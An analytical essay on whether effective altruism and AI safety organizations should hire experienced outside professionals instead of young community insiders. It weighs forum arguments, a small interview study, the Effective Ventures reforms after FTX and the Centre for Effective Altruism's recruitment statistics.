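# Whether AI safety and effective altruism organizations should hire experienced outside professionals

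## The argument that organizations hire too many young insiders

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Its members have started charities, foundations, research institutes and career-advice services. Much of the early work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, came from the same community. AI safety organizations do technical research, work on policy or train newcomers, and many of them depend on grants.

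Both fields grew through universities. Student groups, introductory courses and fellowships (short funded placements) reached people who were still choosing a career, and organizations then hired from among them. Open Philanthropy, then effective altruism's largest funder, listed six project ideas for growing the community. A commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, counted five that concerned young people. The commenter attributed this to funders and community builders having little staff time and spending it on students at the expense of people in mid-career. AI safety has followed a similar route. Kairos (2026), a group that builds recruitment programs for the field, began by supporting university groups and later took over a large research training program. A commenter on the April 2026 post *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* described an outreach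 strategy that had concentrated heavily on the organizers of EA and AI safety groups.

Management became a public issue in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, had been a major EA donor. The collapse hit Effective Ventures, the legal umbrella over about a dozen EA projects, two of whose trustees also held positions at FTX's charitable foundation. An outside law firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, but the organization's everyday management looked bad. Neither its British nor its American entity had a chief executive, so volunteer boards made the decisions. In mid-2022, one in-house lawyer, who had started that July, covered every project operating in Britain, and the American entity had no full-time in-house lawyer.

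In this debate, an *insider* is someone already known in the EA or AI safety community through its groups, courses, fellowships, conferences or employers. An *experienced outside professional* has years of relevant work elsewhere and little or no previous involvement in the community. *Value alignment* means caring about an organization's goals, though some employers mean commitment to EA as a whole and others only to their own mission. *Context* is knowledge of the field's ideas, organizations, people and disputes. A hospital manager may care about AI risk but have no context. Most of the argument concerns *generalist roles*, the field's label for non-research work such as operations, program management and running an organization.

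The critics' case has five premises:

1. Organizations recruit mostly from a young community of insiders.
2. Experience gives people skills that nobody can learn quickly.
3. Outsiders correct groupthink.
4. Capable outsiders exist and would take the jobs.
5. The gain from hiring them outweighs any loss of value alignment or context.

The last of these depends on how much alignment and context are worth, and employers have their own view on that. The other four can be considered first.

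### How the argument developed

The argument developed in forum posts over several years. One critic, drawing on experience of EA from 2015 to 2020, argued that a group with shared values works efficiently in the short run but develops blind spots in the long run. An anonymous manager with about nine years in management roles then criticized how organizations recruit. Organizations had often approached this manager about roles such as chief operating officer or chief of staff, and the manager found many of the job descriptions off-putting. In some, setting up processes made up more than half the work. Others said the role would free the existing leaders to think about strategy. One hiring manager more or less said that a person without a technical background would not be involved in the biggest strategic decisions. The anonymous manager had also heard of a final round in which the "wildcard"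 candidate was a committed EA who had never worked at an EA organization, which suggests that the search was narrow. Another manager, who was involved in hiring for such roles, replied that the problem was smaller than this account suggested and that the case for outside hires was weak.

In March 2024, *Why I worry about about EA leadership* made this argument using two invented LinkedIn profiles. The first person joins an EA organization straight from university and rises to a management role with almost no work experience elsewhere. The second spends about five years in a large company and various industries before returning to EA work. The author expressed "very low confidence" that the first type was too common among leaders, and asked readers for correction. The author also explained in the comments that the second person stays involved in EA throughout by donating, volunteering or going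 to meetups. The post therefore supports choosing insiders with outside experience, rather than outsiders.

Two months later, *Hiring non-EA Talent* (Nesic Skuratova, 2024) made the stronger case. EA Serbia had struggled to attract members, so it hired two part-time employees from completely outside EA, one for marketing and one for outreach, both with experience of the charity world. They took the group's introductory course in their first month. Nesic Skuratova says they made a huge difference to outreach, and one of them began spreading EA ideas among professional contacts. This is a small case, and the employer is judging it. Nesic Skuratova's more useful suggestion is that employers decide job by job how much commitment to EA they need. Someone designing the program of an EA conference needs a lot. An accountant needs a professional qualification, because mission alignment makes no difference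 to the tax office, and a skilled office manager can pick up the ideas during the first few months.

In October 2024, the chief executive of Effective Ventures' American arm looked back on the reforms that followed FTX and concluded that EA organizations often underrate experience relative to intelligence and value alignment. The chief executive had come from Open Philanthropy, so this was criticism from an insider. It did not apply equally to every role. Researchers who decide which causes deserve money do need to share the organization's values. Accountants work from established practice that suits most organizations, and a clever generalist cannot reproduce their training. Lawyers fall between the two, since legal advice affects what an organization can say and do. The chief executive recommended having in-house counsel who understand the mission and can deal with more specialized outside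 firms.

A 2026 forum post suggested why these organizations and experienced managers so rarely meet. Its author wrote that good senior managers get jobs when a recruiter or former colleague approaches them, not by entering rounds with 200 applicants. They have little time for six-week courses or the movement's long reading lists, and they are used to taking over areas they barely know, because their skill is management. An organization that waits for managers who have already read the right books will rarely get one to apply. The author had worked with such managers but offered no data on them.

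### Whom organizations hire

The closest look at recruitment so far is a small interview study that Enisa Ismaili and a co-author published in 2026. They contacted about twenty AI safety organizations and heard back from twelve. By publication they had completed seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written response, so the findings rest on roughly seven people. All were senior staff who ran organizations or teams, mostly in governance and field-building (recruiting and training people for the field). The sample included few technical research groups.

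Four participants said they most often hired for generalist roles through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied the same. Some had tried open advertisements but got few applications, or candidates who lacked context. Generative AI had made matters worse, since anyone can now produce a fluent written application. Organizations hired research managers from past fellowship cohorts, and researchers drifted into management, in one account out of a sense of duty rather than because it suited them. Another participant described operations teams whose members had no operations background and whose work needed correcting. One participant said the average age in AI safety was well below that of any other sector they had worked in.

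Ismaili and the co-author are generalists paying for their own move into AI safety, and they describe themselves as biased toward seeing a gap. They began with a hunch that the field needed a fellowship for people like them. They also concede that people talk about problems more than the absence of them. One interviewee, the leader of a small, established research organization, had solved its latest operations problem through a referral and did not count hiring among its main challenges. Most participants said they would like more outside people in operations and program roles. If they hire insiders anyway, the reason may be habit and convenience more than conviction.

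In a *closed hiring round*, an organization recruits through referrals and personal networks without advertising the job publicly. One field-builder who advises job seekers guessed that 30 to 50 percent of paid roles in the movement go to people found outside open rounds. A commenter agreed, guessing that the share was over 80 percent for senior hires and about 20 percent for junior ones. These guesses are hard to check because job boards list only advertised jobs. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a tally of advertised AI safety jobs, acknowledges this limitation.

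Organizations run closed hiring rounds mostly for practical reasons. An open round in this community can involve several interviews, paid work tests (samples of the job's tasks) and trials lasting days, and managers believe they already know most of the eligible people because the field is so small. William Sceats, a forum commenter, adds that few organizations employ specialist recruiters, and that staff who hire alongside their main work are unsure what a good candidate looks like, so they avoid risk and favor people they know.

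Closed rounds are weaker evidence for the critics than they first appear, though. If good senior managers everywhere get their jobs by being approached or recommended, an 80 percent share would not be peculiar to EA. Whether closed hiring keeps the community young depends on who makes the referrals, since a referral from a former hospital director counts as closed hiring just as much as one from last year's fellowship cohort.

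There is little direct data on who works in these organizations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of everything its author could find in late April of that year, says that in many cases the only sources are outdated or unreliable, and nobody appears to have published a count of staff ages. The best substitute is data on leaders' careers. In reply to the two invented profiles, Lorenzo Buonanno looked up the real careers of 31 people who had agreed to be named as participants in the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leading figures in EA. By a quick count, half were closer to the profile with outside experience. The spreadsheet puts the figure at 14 out of 30, or 47 percent, after leaving out one researcher who did not seem to be a leader.

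Buonanno compiled the list quickly from self-reported profiles, and many of the classifications were judgment calls. For example, Buonanno counted three years as a bank analyst as outside experience, but not two years as an attorney. Buonanno also expected the sample to exaggerate the insider share, because people less close to EA would be less likely to attend such an event or publish their names. The writer who invented the profiles was not reassured, and had hoped that about 70 percent of leaders would have worked elsewhere. Still, half of this group at the very center of the movement had outside experience, which does not fit the picture of a leadership that has never held another job. The claim that organizations recruit through their own networks seems well supported, while the claim that their staff are mostly young is plausible but rests on impressions.

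### What experience adds

Several participants in the interview study said that, for most generalist roles, a competent senior professional can acquire working context in weeks, whereas professional judgment and outside relationships take years to develop. The claim about context is disputed, but a commenter on *Why I worry about about EA leadership* offered some concrete support for the claim about experience. The commenter, who had worked for nearly fifteen years, described learning most from colleagues who had been around long enough to see rare problems. They added that organizations of 5, 20 and 100 people need different controls, and that a team with no experience of the larger size must invent those controls while also trying to grow. While looking for work at EA organizations, they had found managers of sizable teams with only a couple of years of work experience, and application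 processes with little or no consideration of disability.

Effective Ventures had not built a legal team before the crisis, so it bought policy and compliance work from outside firms at short notice and paid significantly more for it. The extra expense came from having too few staff as much as from having too little experience, since an organization with only one lawyer needs more lawyers, whatever their age.

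Years of experience are a crude measure of skill. The commenter with fifteen years had met colleagues whose skills were narrow after forty years of work, and others who had learned a huge amount in five. People can also learn on the job. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* accepts that the field lacks competent generalists and proposes to train ambitious junior people to fill the gap. If that succeeds, the premise holds mainly for law, finance and the management of large teams, where training takes a long time or mistakes are serious.

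### Outsiders as a check on groupthink

One commenter on *Hiring non-EA Talent* argued that an organization that hires only people who already agree with it keeps out alternative ideas. Ordinary people on the staff can also give some warning of how the public will react to a policy. The anonymous manager went further and wanted a permanent critic inside the organization, with access to the same documents as everyone else, because an outside adviser lacks the information and the time to press an objection properly.

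The FTX case does not favor the critics. Under the two-profiles post, a commenter pointed out that Bankman-Fried and the rest of the inner circle had all worked for large companies first, two at the trading firm Jane Street, one at Google and one at Facebook. Their stints were shorter than five years, and a trading firm teaches little about governing a charity, but corporate experience alone did not stop them. The detractor's value also depends on rank. An outsider whom the leadership overrules on every strategic question corrects nothing, and the hiring manager who answered the anonymous post expected to overrule such people often. The premise is reasonable as a general point about groups, but none of these writers documents a decision that an outsider's objection improved.

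### Whether capable outsiders would come

The sharpest objection to outside hiring, raised in another comment on *Hiring non-EA Talent*, is the question of why a strong candidate would accept less than the market wage at an organization of low conventional status. This is a problem of *adverse selection*, in which the people who accept an offer tend to be worse than average because the offer is unattractive to the best. An outsider who doesn't believe in the cause may take the job for lack of better offers. A believer has a good reason to take it anyway, so the most talented applicant may well be an EA.

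Another commenter answered that most EA organizations pay much better than other charities and compete with mid-to-high-paying private employers, at least at the junior level. The objector agreed that groups close to Open Philanthropy pay in the top tenth of the charity sector, but argued that people who accept charity pay for the satisfaction of doing good get more of it at a famous charity, while ambitious people look at lifetime earnings. The objector added that the few very good candidates who want what EA organizations offer will rarely hear of the jobs.

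People can think one organization's mission is important for their own reasons without being interested in the rest of the movement, so the objection is weakest where it assumes that only EAs believe in the work. Some of the hiring staff in the interview study drew the opposite conclusion from the pay gap, that anyone who applies at current salaries has already shown commitment. A pay cut probably deters both people who don't care about the work and some who do but have a mortgage. The objection remains fairly strong for senior posts, where private-sector alternatives pay the most.

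Some capable outsiders have taken these jobs. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement of a 2026 panel, introduces Joping Chai, who joined the AI safety group Apollo Research as people and operations manager after working at BCG X, the e-commerce company Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division. One interviewee described a senior professional with no AI safety experience who learned enough in weeks to make a large difference in dealing with outside institutions. An EA conference in Utrecht hired an event manager who had never heard of EA, and a colleague called her amazing. Pleased employers chose to mention these successes, so they show that such hires can work but not how often. Effective Ventures, after a long hiring process for a new American chief executive, found nobody with enough of both context and operations experience. The job was also stressful, open to public criticism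 and due to disappear as the organization wound down.

There may be more experienced candidates than employers think. After the interview study reported a shortage of senior people, the organizer of a career bootcamp wrote, with some surprise, that relatively large numbers of experienced, accomplished professionals were coming through the program, many of them generalists interested in AI safety. The organizer asked for introductions to employers who were struggling to find such people. The field-builder who guessed at the share of closed rounds had met dozens of similar professionals at conferences. They had taken an introductory course, decided to change career and applied for advertised jobs, sometimes more junior than the ones they held, but were rejected early and without feedback. The field-builder thought many of them had the skills but lacked context.

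## Why employers look for shared values and knowledge of the field

An employer who turns down an experienced applicant as "not aligned" could mean that the applicant lacks any of four things. Commitment to the organization's mission means sharing its goals, such as reducing catastrophes caused by AI. Commitment to effective altruism means accepting its wider program of comparing causes and working on whichever does the most good. Context means knowledge of the field. Cultural fit means being comfortable with how people in these organizations work, which includes putting numbers on their uncertainty, spelling out their reasoning and ignoring some ordinary office conventions.

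Suppose a hospital manager has worried about AI for a year and applies, at two-thirds of their present salary, to be chief of staff at a small AI policy group. Their commitment to the mission is fairly clear. They give to a local hospice and think ranking charities by cost-effectiveness is cold, so they have little commitment to EA. They don't know how the group differs from its rivals or who funds it, so they have little context. Years of meetings with surgeons have made them comfortable with blunt argument, but they have never put a percentage on a forecast, so their cultural fit is partial. If the employer gives a single overall score, the manager probably fails. But the most serious gap for this job is the lack of context, which the manager can work to fix.

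The interview study of AI safety organizations suggested that some mistake limited knowledge of the field for weak commitment to shared values. A commenter on *Hiring non-EA Talent* pointed out that commitment to EA and commitment to the mission overlap almost completely at organizations like the Centre for Effective Altruism, but only by accident at many others. The commenter added that seeming "EA" also goes with a certain thinking style, social network and class background, which employers may not want to select for.

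### Decisions that depend on unusual beliefs

80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that grew out of EA, explained in 2026 why employers want even senior operations staff to know about AI safety. Its *Scaling organisations making AI go well* gives three reasons: these staff make judgment calls that depend on the field's beliefs, people work better in a culture they share, and training takes time.

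The most important reason is judgment. Senior staff make decisions for the whole organization and sometimes stand in for its leaders. Some teams believe that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could lead to human extinction within ten years. Others think the main beneficiaries of their work may be digital minds that don't exist yet. Such beliefs affect budgets, the choice of partners and how much bad publicity is worth risking. A manager trained in ordinary charities might build reserves and grow slowly so that the organization lasts. That could be a serious mistake if the next five years matter far more than the twenty after them, and a well-trained manager might be especially likely to make it.

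The hiring manager who answered the anonymous critic gave three examples of decisions that need context: whether to hire junior or senior researchers, who the research is for, and whether to encourage weekend work. The critic replied that these questions come up in any workplace, and that people who had seen several workplace cultures would have better instincts about weekends. Another commenter said that how much to sacrifice for speed depends on the organization's goals, but predicting how weekend work affects a team takes experience of seeing it. Two people can combine this knowledge if each respects what the other knows. This weakens the employers' claim, because it means that someone involved in a strategic decision needs context, but not everyone does.

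80,000 Hours compares AI safety groups to climate charities and political parties, where staff are happier and do better work if they believe in the cause. This is a reason to look for commitment to the mission, but it gives employers little reason to look for commitment to EA.

Much of the field's knowledge is unwritten, and busy staff hesitate to spend time passing it on. *Hiring non-EA Talent* lists Fermi estimates (rough calculations from a few guessed quantities) and double cruxing (a search by two people who disagree for the point that would change both their minds) among the things a newcomer has to learn. A competent professional can grasp either quickly, but a colleague has to stop and explain it, and a dozen such interruptions slow the work. Still, explaining vocabulary takes only hours or days, which is little compared with the years of management experience a newcomer may bring.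 Teaching someone to judge strategy takes longer, and some organizations already try to do it through reading groups, conferences and mentors.

Employers also have trouble telling whether a manager has good judgment. Researchers can show their papers, but a manager's best decisions leave little for a stranger to inspect. Few jobs outside the field give any practice in AI safety strategy, either. Employers therefore have another reason to rely on referrals.

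How much shared values and knowledge of the field matter depends on the employer and the job. 80,000 Hours contrasts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose detailed worldview affects all its work, with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which covers many research areas and has less of a house view. It also expects the bar to be lower for well-defined work such as setting up HR or IT systems.

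### Value drift and promotion

*Value drift* is a gradual change in an organization's aims as people who do not share them join and gain seniority. Someone indifferent to the mission may do good work, win promotion, join interview panels and pick colleagues with similar priorities. After this has happened enough times, the organization may choose projects that look respectable over the ones it was founded to do. A commenter on *Hiring non-EA Talent* considered this the main drawback the post had missed, because the pressure toward the mainstream is subtle and becomes visible only over long periods.

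The commenter expected someone to ask why EAs should trust their own judgment over other people's, and answered that anyone without a particularly high regard for EA should find a group they admire more. That is reasonable advice for a job seeker, but it doesn't help a board judge a change in direction. If new staff push an AI safety group toward more conventional projects, the group may be losing its purpose, or its old projects may have been bad. The worry that new staff will make a group lose its purpose is plausible, but neither the commenter nor the others who raise it name an organization where this happened.

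The danger also depends on who joins and when. Nesic Skuratova warns against hiring outsiders first and then growing quickly, because early hires shape the culture. She thinks someone who agrees with EA ideas but gives them a small place in their life is unlikely to do harm, while someone apathetic or hostile may do more harm than good despite strong skills. 80,000 Hours knows of at least one AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year. About half its staff would then be new, so it has good reason to worry about drift, but also to want managers who have seen an organization double in size before.

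Animal advocates have had a similar argument. *Talent value alignment and scaling the animal movement*, by an advocate with over twenty years' experience in training and organizational change, gives a reason for alignment that does not rely on drift. It argues that alignment matters most in leadership and in ambiguous work that is hard to monitor. A manager can't check every decision in such jobs, and people who care about the mission are often readier to challenge a bad one.

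Promotion creates another difficulty. An organization might hire an event manager who has no interest in its goals, and two years later that person might apply to run its fellowship program. Choosing a less qualified colleague who shares the leaders' aims would probably start a conflict. The commenter who warned of value drift also raised this problem, but thought accountants were more likely to be happy staying in their specialty. In the discussion of the interview study, a commenter with little management experience said an organization must either severely limit a person's promotion, which is awkward, or hire someone aligned enough to rise. This commenter thought that even if a specialist is never promoted, another organization in the field might hire them for a job that doesn't suit them.

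Other employers also limit where some jobs can lead. Hospitals do not make their finance directors surgeons, and finance directors rarely resent it, because they knew the limits of the job when they took it. An AI safety group can be equally clear with candidates before they accept a job. If the event manager only lacked context, the limit need not be permanent, since they should learn much of what they need in two years inside the organization. If they still don't care about the goals, the objection to promoting them remains.

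### Skills against context

In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, gergo (2025), a field-builder who had met dozens of rejected professionals at conferences, compares candidates by their skills and their context. Jobs call for different amounts of each, and candidates do better the more they have of both. Experienced newcomers have strong skills but too little context, which gergo thinks is why they get rejected early.

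By gergo's estimate, context matters less in operations, marketing and communications, in experimental technical research (such as studying what happens inside a model), and in specialties such as information security and compute governance (policy on the chips that AI needs). It matters more in field-building, theoretical research, broad policy and strategy, fundraising from the community's own donors, and middle and upper management. A hardware engineer commented that lack of context had not held back their job applications, which is consistent with this estimate but is only one case.

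Head of operations is on both of gergo's lists and is one of the hardest posts for organizations to fill. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* uses anecdotes to describe the market for senior operations staff as mostly "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". Gergo expects employers facing that choice to prefer the junior. For a senior job that needs a lot of context, they would rather hire a less experienced insider than risk arguing with an experienced professional about which AI risks matter most. They also expect older people to be harder to persuade, which gergo thinks is probably true on average.

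gergo had no count of hires to support this prediction. If it is right, employers discount experience most in senior posts, where it should matter most. A small team cannot debate every week whether AI is dangerous at all, but an employer who wants to avoid that argument should ask candidates about that specific belief. A candidate who accepts that the danger is serious but thinks the organization's plan is poor offers the kind of challenge the critics want.

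The list of things gergo counts as context makes the confusion worse. It includes knowledge that would help in many of these jobs, such as what each organization does and how it expects its work to reduce risk. It also includes volunteering in the movement, posting on its forums and registering in its directories of people. These are signs of membership, and they don't reliably show how much an applicant cares about AI risk. The animal advocate quoted earlier treats courses, volunteering and online discussion as partial and imperfect signals of alignment for much the same reason.

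Vocabulary is even easier to fake. One commenter on the anonymous manager's post felt that people in the community took an idea more seriously when it was written in jargon than in plain English. The manager denied generally selecting for jargon, and had argued for hiring senior operations staff who had read relatively little on LessWrong, a forum where much of this jargon is common. David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, wrote in reply to gergo that applicants need to understand the idea of fast AI development but don't need to know the phrase "takeoff speed". They do have to take AI risk seriously and believe that powerful AI may arrive fairly soon. So even an employer who tries to hire beyond the community, as Kristoffersson does, may screen for a forecast as well as for values. Kristoffersson warned that his approach might be unusual.

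Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, suspected less defensible reasons. He had often met young people in EA who assumed that older colleagues would be closed-minded or hard to work with. He also thought that "value alignment" in practice included left-leaning politics and atheism, which have no logical connection to AI safety. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, said the account of age bias did not match his experience. He had needed to learn the subject and the community's way of communicating, much as in any change of field, and found people receptive. He agreed that EA leans left, but thought AI safety nonprofits did so less than other nonprofits. Gruban works for Successif, which helps mid-career professionals enter the field, so he sees many such cases and has some interest in encouraging them. Even he said that organizations unaware of their biases sometimes hire people very like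 their founders.

Two personal accounts cannot show how common age bias is, but gergo's prediction describes a form of it. An employer who rejects a 55-year-old because older people tend to be stubborn, without finding out whether this candidate is stubborn, is basing the decision on age.

### How long context takes to learn

Employers lose the most by requiring context in advance if experienced people can pick it up quickly. Several participants in the interview study thought that weeks were enough for most generalist roles, and gergo agrees that newcomers can improve fast. A commenter on the study suspected that people who say this have low standards, and thought that learning that quickly would take a great deal of individual mentoring, which hardly anyone provides. Newcomers can reduce the field's competing worldviews to a few bullet points and believe they understand them, a mistake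 the commenter admitted making.

Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking for himself, thought some senior jobs could take much longer to learn. A former venture capitalist might have excellent skills for choosing grants, but would need to know more than the main concepts and a list of organizations. They might have to understand the weaknesses of each strategy for reducing risk and the rest of the funding landscape. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly claims that field-building needs tacit knowledge that reading groups cannot teach. Its author learned through a six-month full-time fellowship and had been around AI safety for only four months when the review appeared.

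The author went further and wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the community, apart from EA organizers. When a reader questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, since their job titles probably don't include the word "fieldbuilding". Another commenter still found the claim astounding. The environmental movement has been building a field for decades, and the Sierra Club has chapters in every US state. The movement's organizers have the skill, but they would have to learn which AI safety groups are any good.

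Part of this dispute is about how much knowledge of the field is enough. An operations manager may well learn in a few weeks who everyone is and what the organization is for. Judging whether a rival's research agenda deserves ten million dollars is much harder. The two sides also disagree about the facts, and neither has tracked how new hires' judgment improves.

### Grantmaking as the hard case

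Choosing grants takes a lot of context and judgment. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, who distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They can shape strategy for the whole field, as 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* points out, so a bad hire could do far more damage in grantmaking than in most operations jobs.

In 2025, the executive director of an American advocacy group said that the main AI safety funders had far too little political advocacy experience on their staff. The director checked public profiles at five funders and found one definite advocacy expert, five possible ones and ten people with a little political experience. The director counted each possible expert as half an expert and each of the ten as 15 percent of one, for a total of five, compared with the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers.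 Those weights are arbitrary, and Open Philanthropy had declined to fund the director's group. But even if the five counted in full and the ten as half, the total would be 11, fewer than the 15 people whose background was mainly in research.

The critic also estimated that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and blamed the grantmakers' backgrounds for funding that maintained this ratio. The census cannot establish that cause, because funders who already believed in research would hire researchers.

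*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports three arguments in reply from an anonymous AI governance grantmaker who entered the profession early in their career. The first is that senior AI safety people usually have more valuable things to do than evaluate grants. The second is that funders must often choose between an aligned novice and an experienced outsider, and because the outsiders don't always succeed, it is usually better to hire someone young and let them learn. The third is that advocacy experience teaches less than people think, because advocates wait a long time for results and can rarely tell which of their actions helped.

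The argument about senior people's time is sound for people already in the field, but it doesn't justify passing over outside professionals. A foundation that hires a lobbyist who has spent twenty years on other issues takes nobody away from AI safety work.

The preference for novices has some support. Luke Muehlhauser, who posts on the forum as lukeprog, leads the AI governance and policy team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) writes that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight from university. Four such hires on his team gave away large sums and contributed to strategy in their first 18 months. That shows they could do the work, though the amount they gave away is weak evidence of whether the grants were good. He adds that senior and specialist posts, such as an expert on China, need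 several years' experience, and that a team can hire only as many beginners as it has managers to supervise.

The anonymous grantmaker also reasoned that value alignment and initiative do not depend on experience. This supports considering young candidates, but not preferring them. If values are unrelated to age, employers should choose an experienced applicant who has shown commitment over a young one. Preferring young candidates makes sense only if few such experienced people apply.

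The argument about feedback is partly right, because nobody can observe how much a law reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe. But lobbyists do learn which committee staff return calls, whether a bill has any support and how much a campaign costs, and funders need to know these things to judge a proposal. Grantmakers also get weak feedback, and learn no faster than advocates whether their choices helped. The critic had also noted that feedback is weak, but concluded that funders need advocacy experts on staff, where colleagues find them harder to ignore, because events will not correct a funder's mistakes in time.

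How much context a grantmaker needs depends on the kind of grantmaking. The writer Scott Alexander has sometimes served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which brings in people who have been around the community for a while to investigate for a month or two and direct millions of dollars. Alexander asked why a larger funder could not do the same if the work was that easy. lukeprog answered by distinguishing between responding to applications and creating projects, which means identifying a gap, designing an organization to fill it and finding a founder. Creating projects takes far more time and context. An outside expert in advocacy could therefore be useful much sooner in judging applications from advocacy groups than in creating projects. Coefficient Giving advertised more than ten jobs in 2026 at all levels of seniority, and most of them, as advertised, were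 open to outsiders because they called for good general judgment and the ability to get up to speed quickly in complex areas.

A funder can also pay for expertise without making a permanent hire. One commenter on gergo's post connects organizations with lobbyists who have 20 to 40 years' experience for particular projects, which avoids the promotion problem and most of the risk of value drift. The 2025 critic doubted that funders would listen to consultants. A grantmaker can ignore a consultant without the awkwardness that can come from overruling a manager.

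Payroll raises few of these difficulties. Mistakes usually come to light within months, and the person who does the work can have a good career without ever setting strategy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* calls finance and legal work "hard ops", for which organizations can typically hire outsiders. It contrasts this with "soft ops", such as program management, which usually needs context. How much a job requires knowledge of the field also depends on the organization's size. In a small organization, the person who runs payroll may also plan events and answer the shared inbox, so almost every operations job needs some familiarity with the field. A larger one can employ an accountant who only does the accounts.

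## Whether experience or community involvement predicts good hires

A proper test of this argument would compare how managers rate the work of insiders and experienced outside professionals in closely matched jobs. If most of the insiders run research programs and most of the outsiders run payroll, a gap in their ratings may come from the difference in jobs. Managers would also need to rate everyone more than once, perhaps after six months and again after two years, because outsiders may start behind and catch up.

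By the usual statistical conventions, such a test needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average employee and one who outperforms 69 percent of colleagues. An AI safety nonprofit with 40 staff could not run one alone, but a large funder could run one across its grantees. Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI safety or effective altruism. The available evidence is much weaker or comes from ordinary companies.

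### Outside experts at Effective Ventures

*Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), by the chief executive Zach Robinson, concluded that EA organizations often underrate experience. One commenter had expected to agree, having wanted Effective Ventures to hire more outside experts. To support the case, they made a spreadsheet of all the organization's major problems they knew of and noted whether experts from outside EA had helped. The experts had done better than EAs in some cases and worse in about as many. The next person to reply had done a similar exercise and also found mixed results, with stark examples in both directions. The first commenter, whom the second called Ben without giving a surname, was probably Ben West, a former interim managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was one of Effective Ventures' projects.

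The first result deserves some weight because the commenter had hoped for the opposite. But the spreadsheet is unpublished, and neither person gave the number of cases or explained what counted as doing better. A list of major problems also leaves out the ones people avoided. If an experienced finance director notices that a charity relies too heavily on one donor and builds up a reserve, the spreadsheet won't include the problem this prevented.

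Another commenter asked whether Effective Ventures had called in most of these experts after a problem had developed. If so, the experts were working inside a system that insiders had built. Robinson's account partly supports this objection. The quality of the outside lawyers varied a lot, Effective Ventures chose them in a hurry, and changing lawyers halfway through a complicated case is slow and expensive. Some of the experts' failures may therefore have come from rushed selection. An organization that hired experienced staff without that time pressure might do better, but the spreadsheet can't show whether it would.

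Robinson replied that the two views might be compatible. He accepted that alignment matters most in some cases, but thought it was hard to tell in advance which ones. Almost any mixture of results would fit that position. But his examples suggest a way to test it, because he expected experience to matter most in accounting and shared values to matter most in research on causes. Sorting the spreadsheet by type of work might show experts doing better on the accounts and worse on strategy, a pattern that an even split overall could hide.

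The first commenter also warned against confusing two kinds of people whom employers call aligned. People who sincerely try to do their job well are very valuable, but those who say they care about the mission and do little for it are not. If employers often confuse the two, measures of community involvement will predict good work poorly, even if commitment matters a lot.

### Recruitment data from the Centre for Effective Altruism

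The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's EA Global conferences, is one of the few employers to have published recruitment data. *Does participation in Effective Altruism predict success when applying to CEA?* (AK. and West, 2022) covers 492 applicants for eight jobs open in 2021 and 2022. The jobs included executive assistant, software engineer and posts supporting EA groups. Applicants could tick 11 kinds of involvement, such as reading the EA Forum regularly, leading a group or donating part of their income.

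Applicants who had attended EA Global or a similar retreat had 2.26 times the odds of passing the trial task, the centre's version of a work test. Odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. Overall, 62 of the 492 applicants passed, or about 12.6 percent. Compared with that average, 2.26 times the odds corresponds to a chance of about 25 percent, roughly double.

That is a fairly large difference, but it measures the employer's choices, not anyone's later performance. If a hiring manager prefers people who go to conferences, more of them will pass, whether or not the preference is wise. A trial task is closer to real work than an interview is, but the analysis counts everyone whom the centre rejected at an earlier stage as having failed the task. Conference-goers also had 2.52 times the odds of getting through the first sift of applications, which would raise their figure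 for the trial task even if they did no better on it.

Other results in the same data are harder to attribute to ability. Applicants who had read one of three well-known EA books had 2.80 times the odds of passing the sift, but AK. and West found no significant link between reading them and passing the screening interview. Applicants who said they had chosen a job or degree on EA principles had 0.39 times the odds of passing the trial task. West suspected that people who are barely involved tick that box more readily than committed members, who hold themselves to a higher standard. He may be right, in which case ticking the box is a poor measure of commitment.

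According to the study's summary, people with no involvement were significantly less likely to pass any stage. They probably did do worse than average, but the significance test doesn't establish this, because it compares their odds of passing with even odds, a 50 percent chance. For the trial task, the model's estimated odds for an applicant who ticked nothing are 0.08, or a chance of about 7 percent. With an average pass rate of 12.6 percent, nearly any large group of applicants would fall significantly below 50 percent.

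AK. and West advised hiring managers not to filter strongly on involvement. Their model for the trial task correctly identified 84 percent of the people who passed and 59 percent of those who didn't. Used as a filter, it would have rejected about 10 of the centre's 62 successful candidates and left about 176 unsuccessful ones to assess. The model performed weakly even though the centre's work is running the EA community, where involvement should be more useful than almost anywhere else.

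A companion study, *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's Full-Stack Engineer* (2022), examined whether experience predicted success among 85 applicants for one programming job. The applicants had worked for 9.4 years on average. Each extra year of experience multiplied the odds of passing the sift by 1.01 and the odds of passing the trial task by 0.90, but neither result was statistically significant. Degrees, typing errors and a previous job at a large technology company also did not reliably predict success.

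The sample is far too small to show that experience is useless. Only 35 people took the trial task, and eight passed. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.74 to 1.03 for each year of experience. Over ten years, those figures compound to about 0.05 and 1.34, so ten more years of experience might have cut an applicant's odds of passing by 95 percent or raised them by a third. At the sift, ten more years might have cut the odds by 40 percent or more than doubled them.

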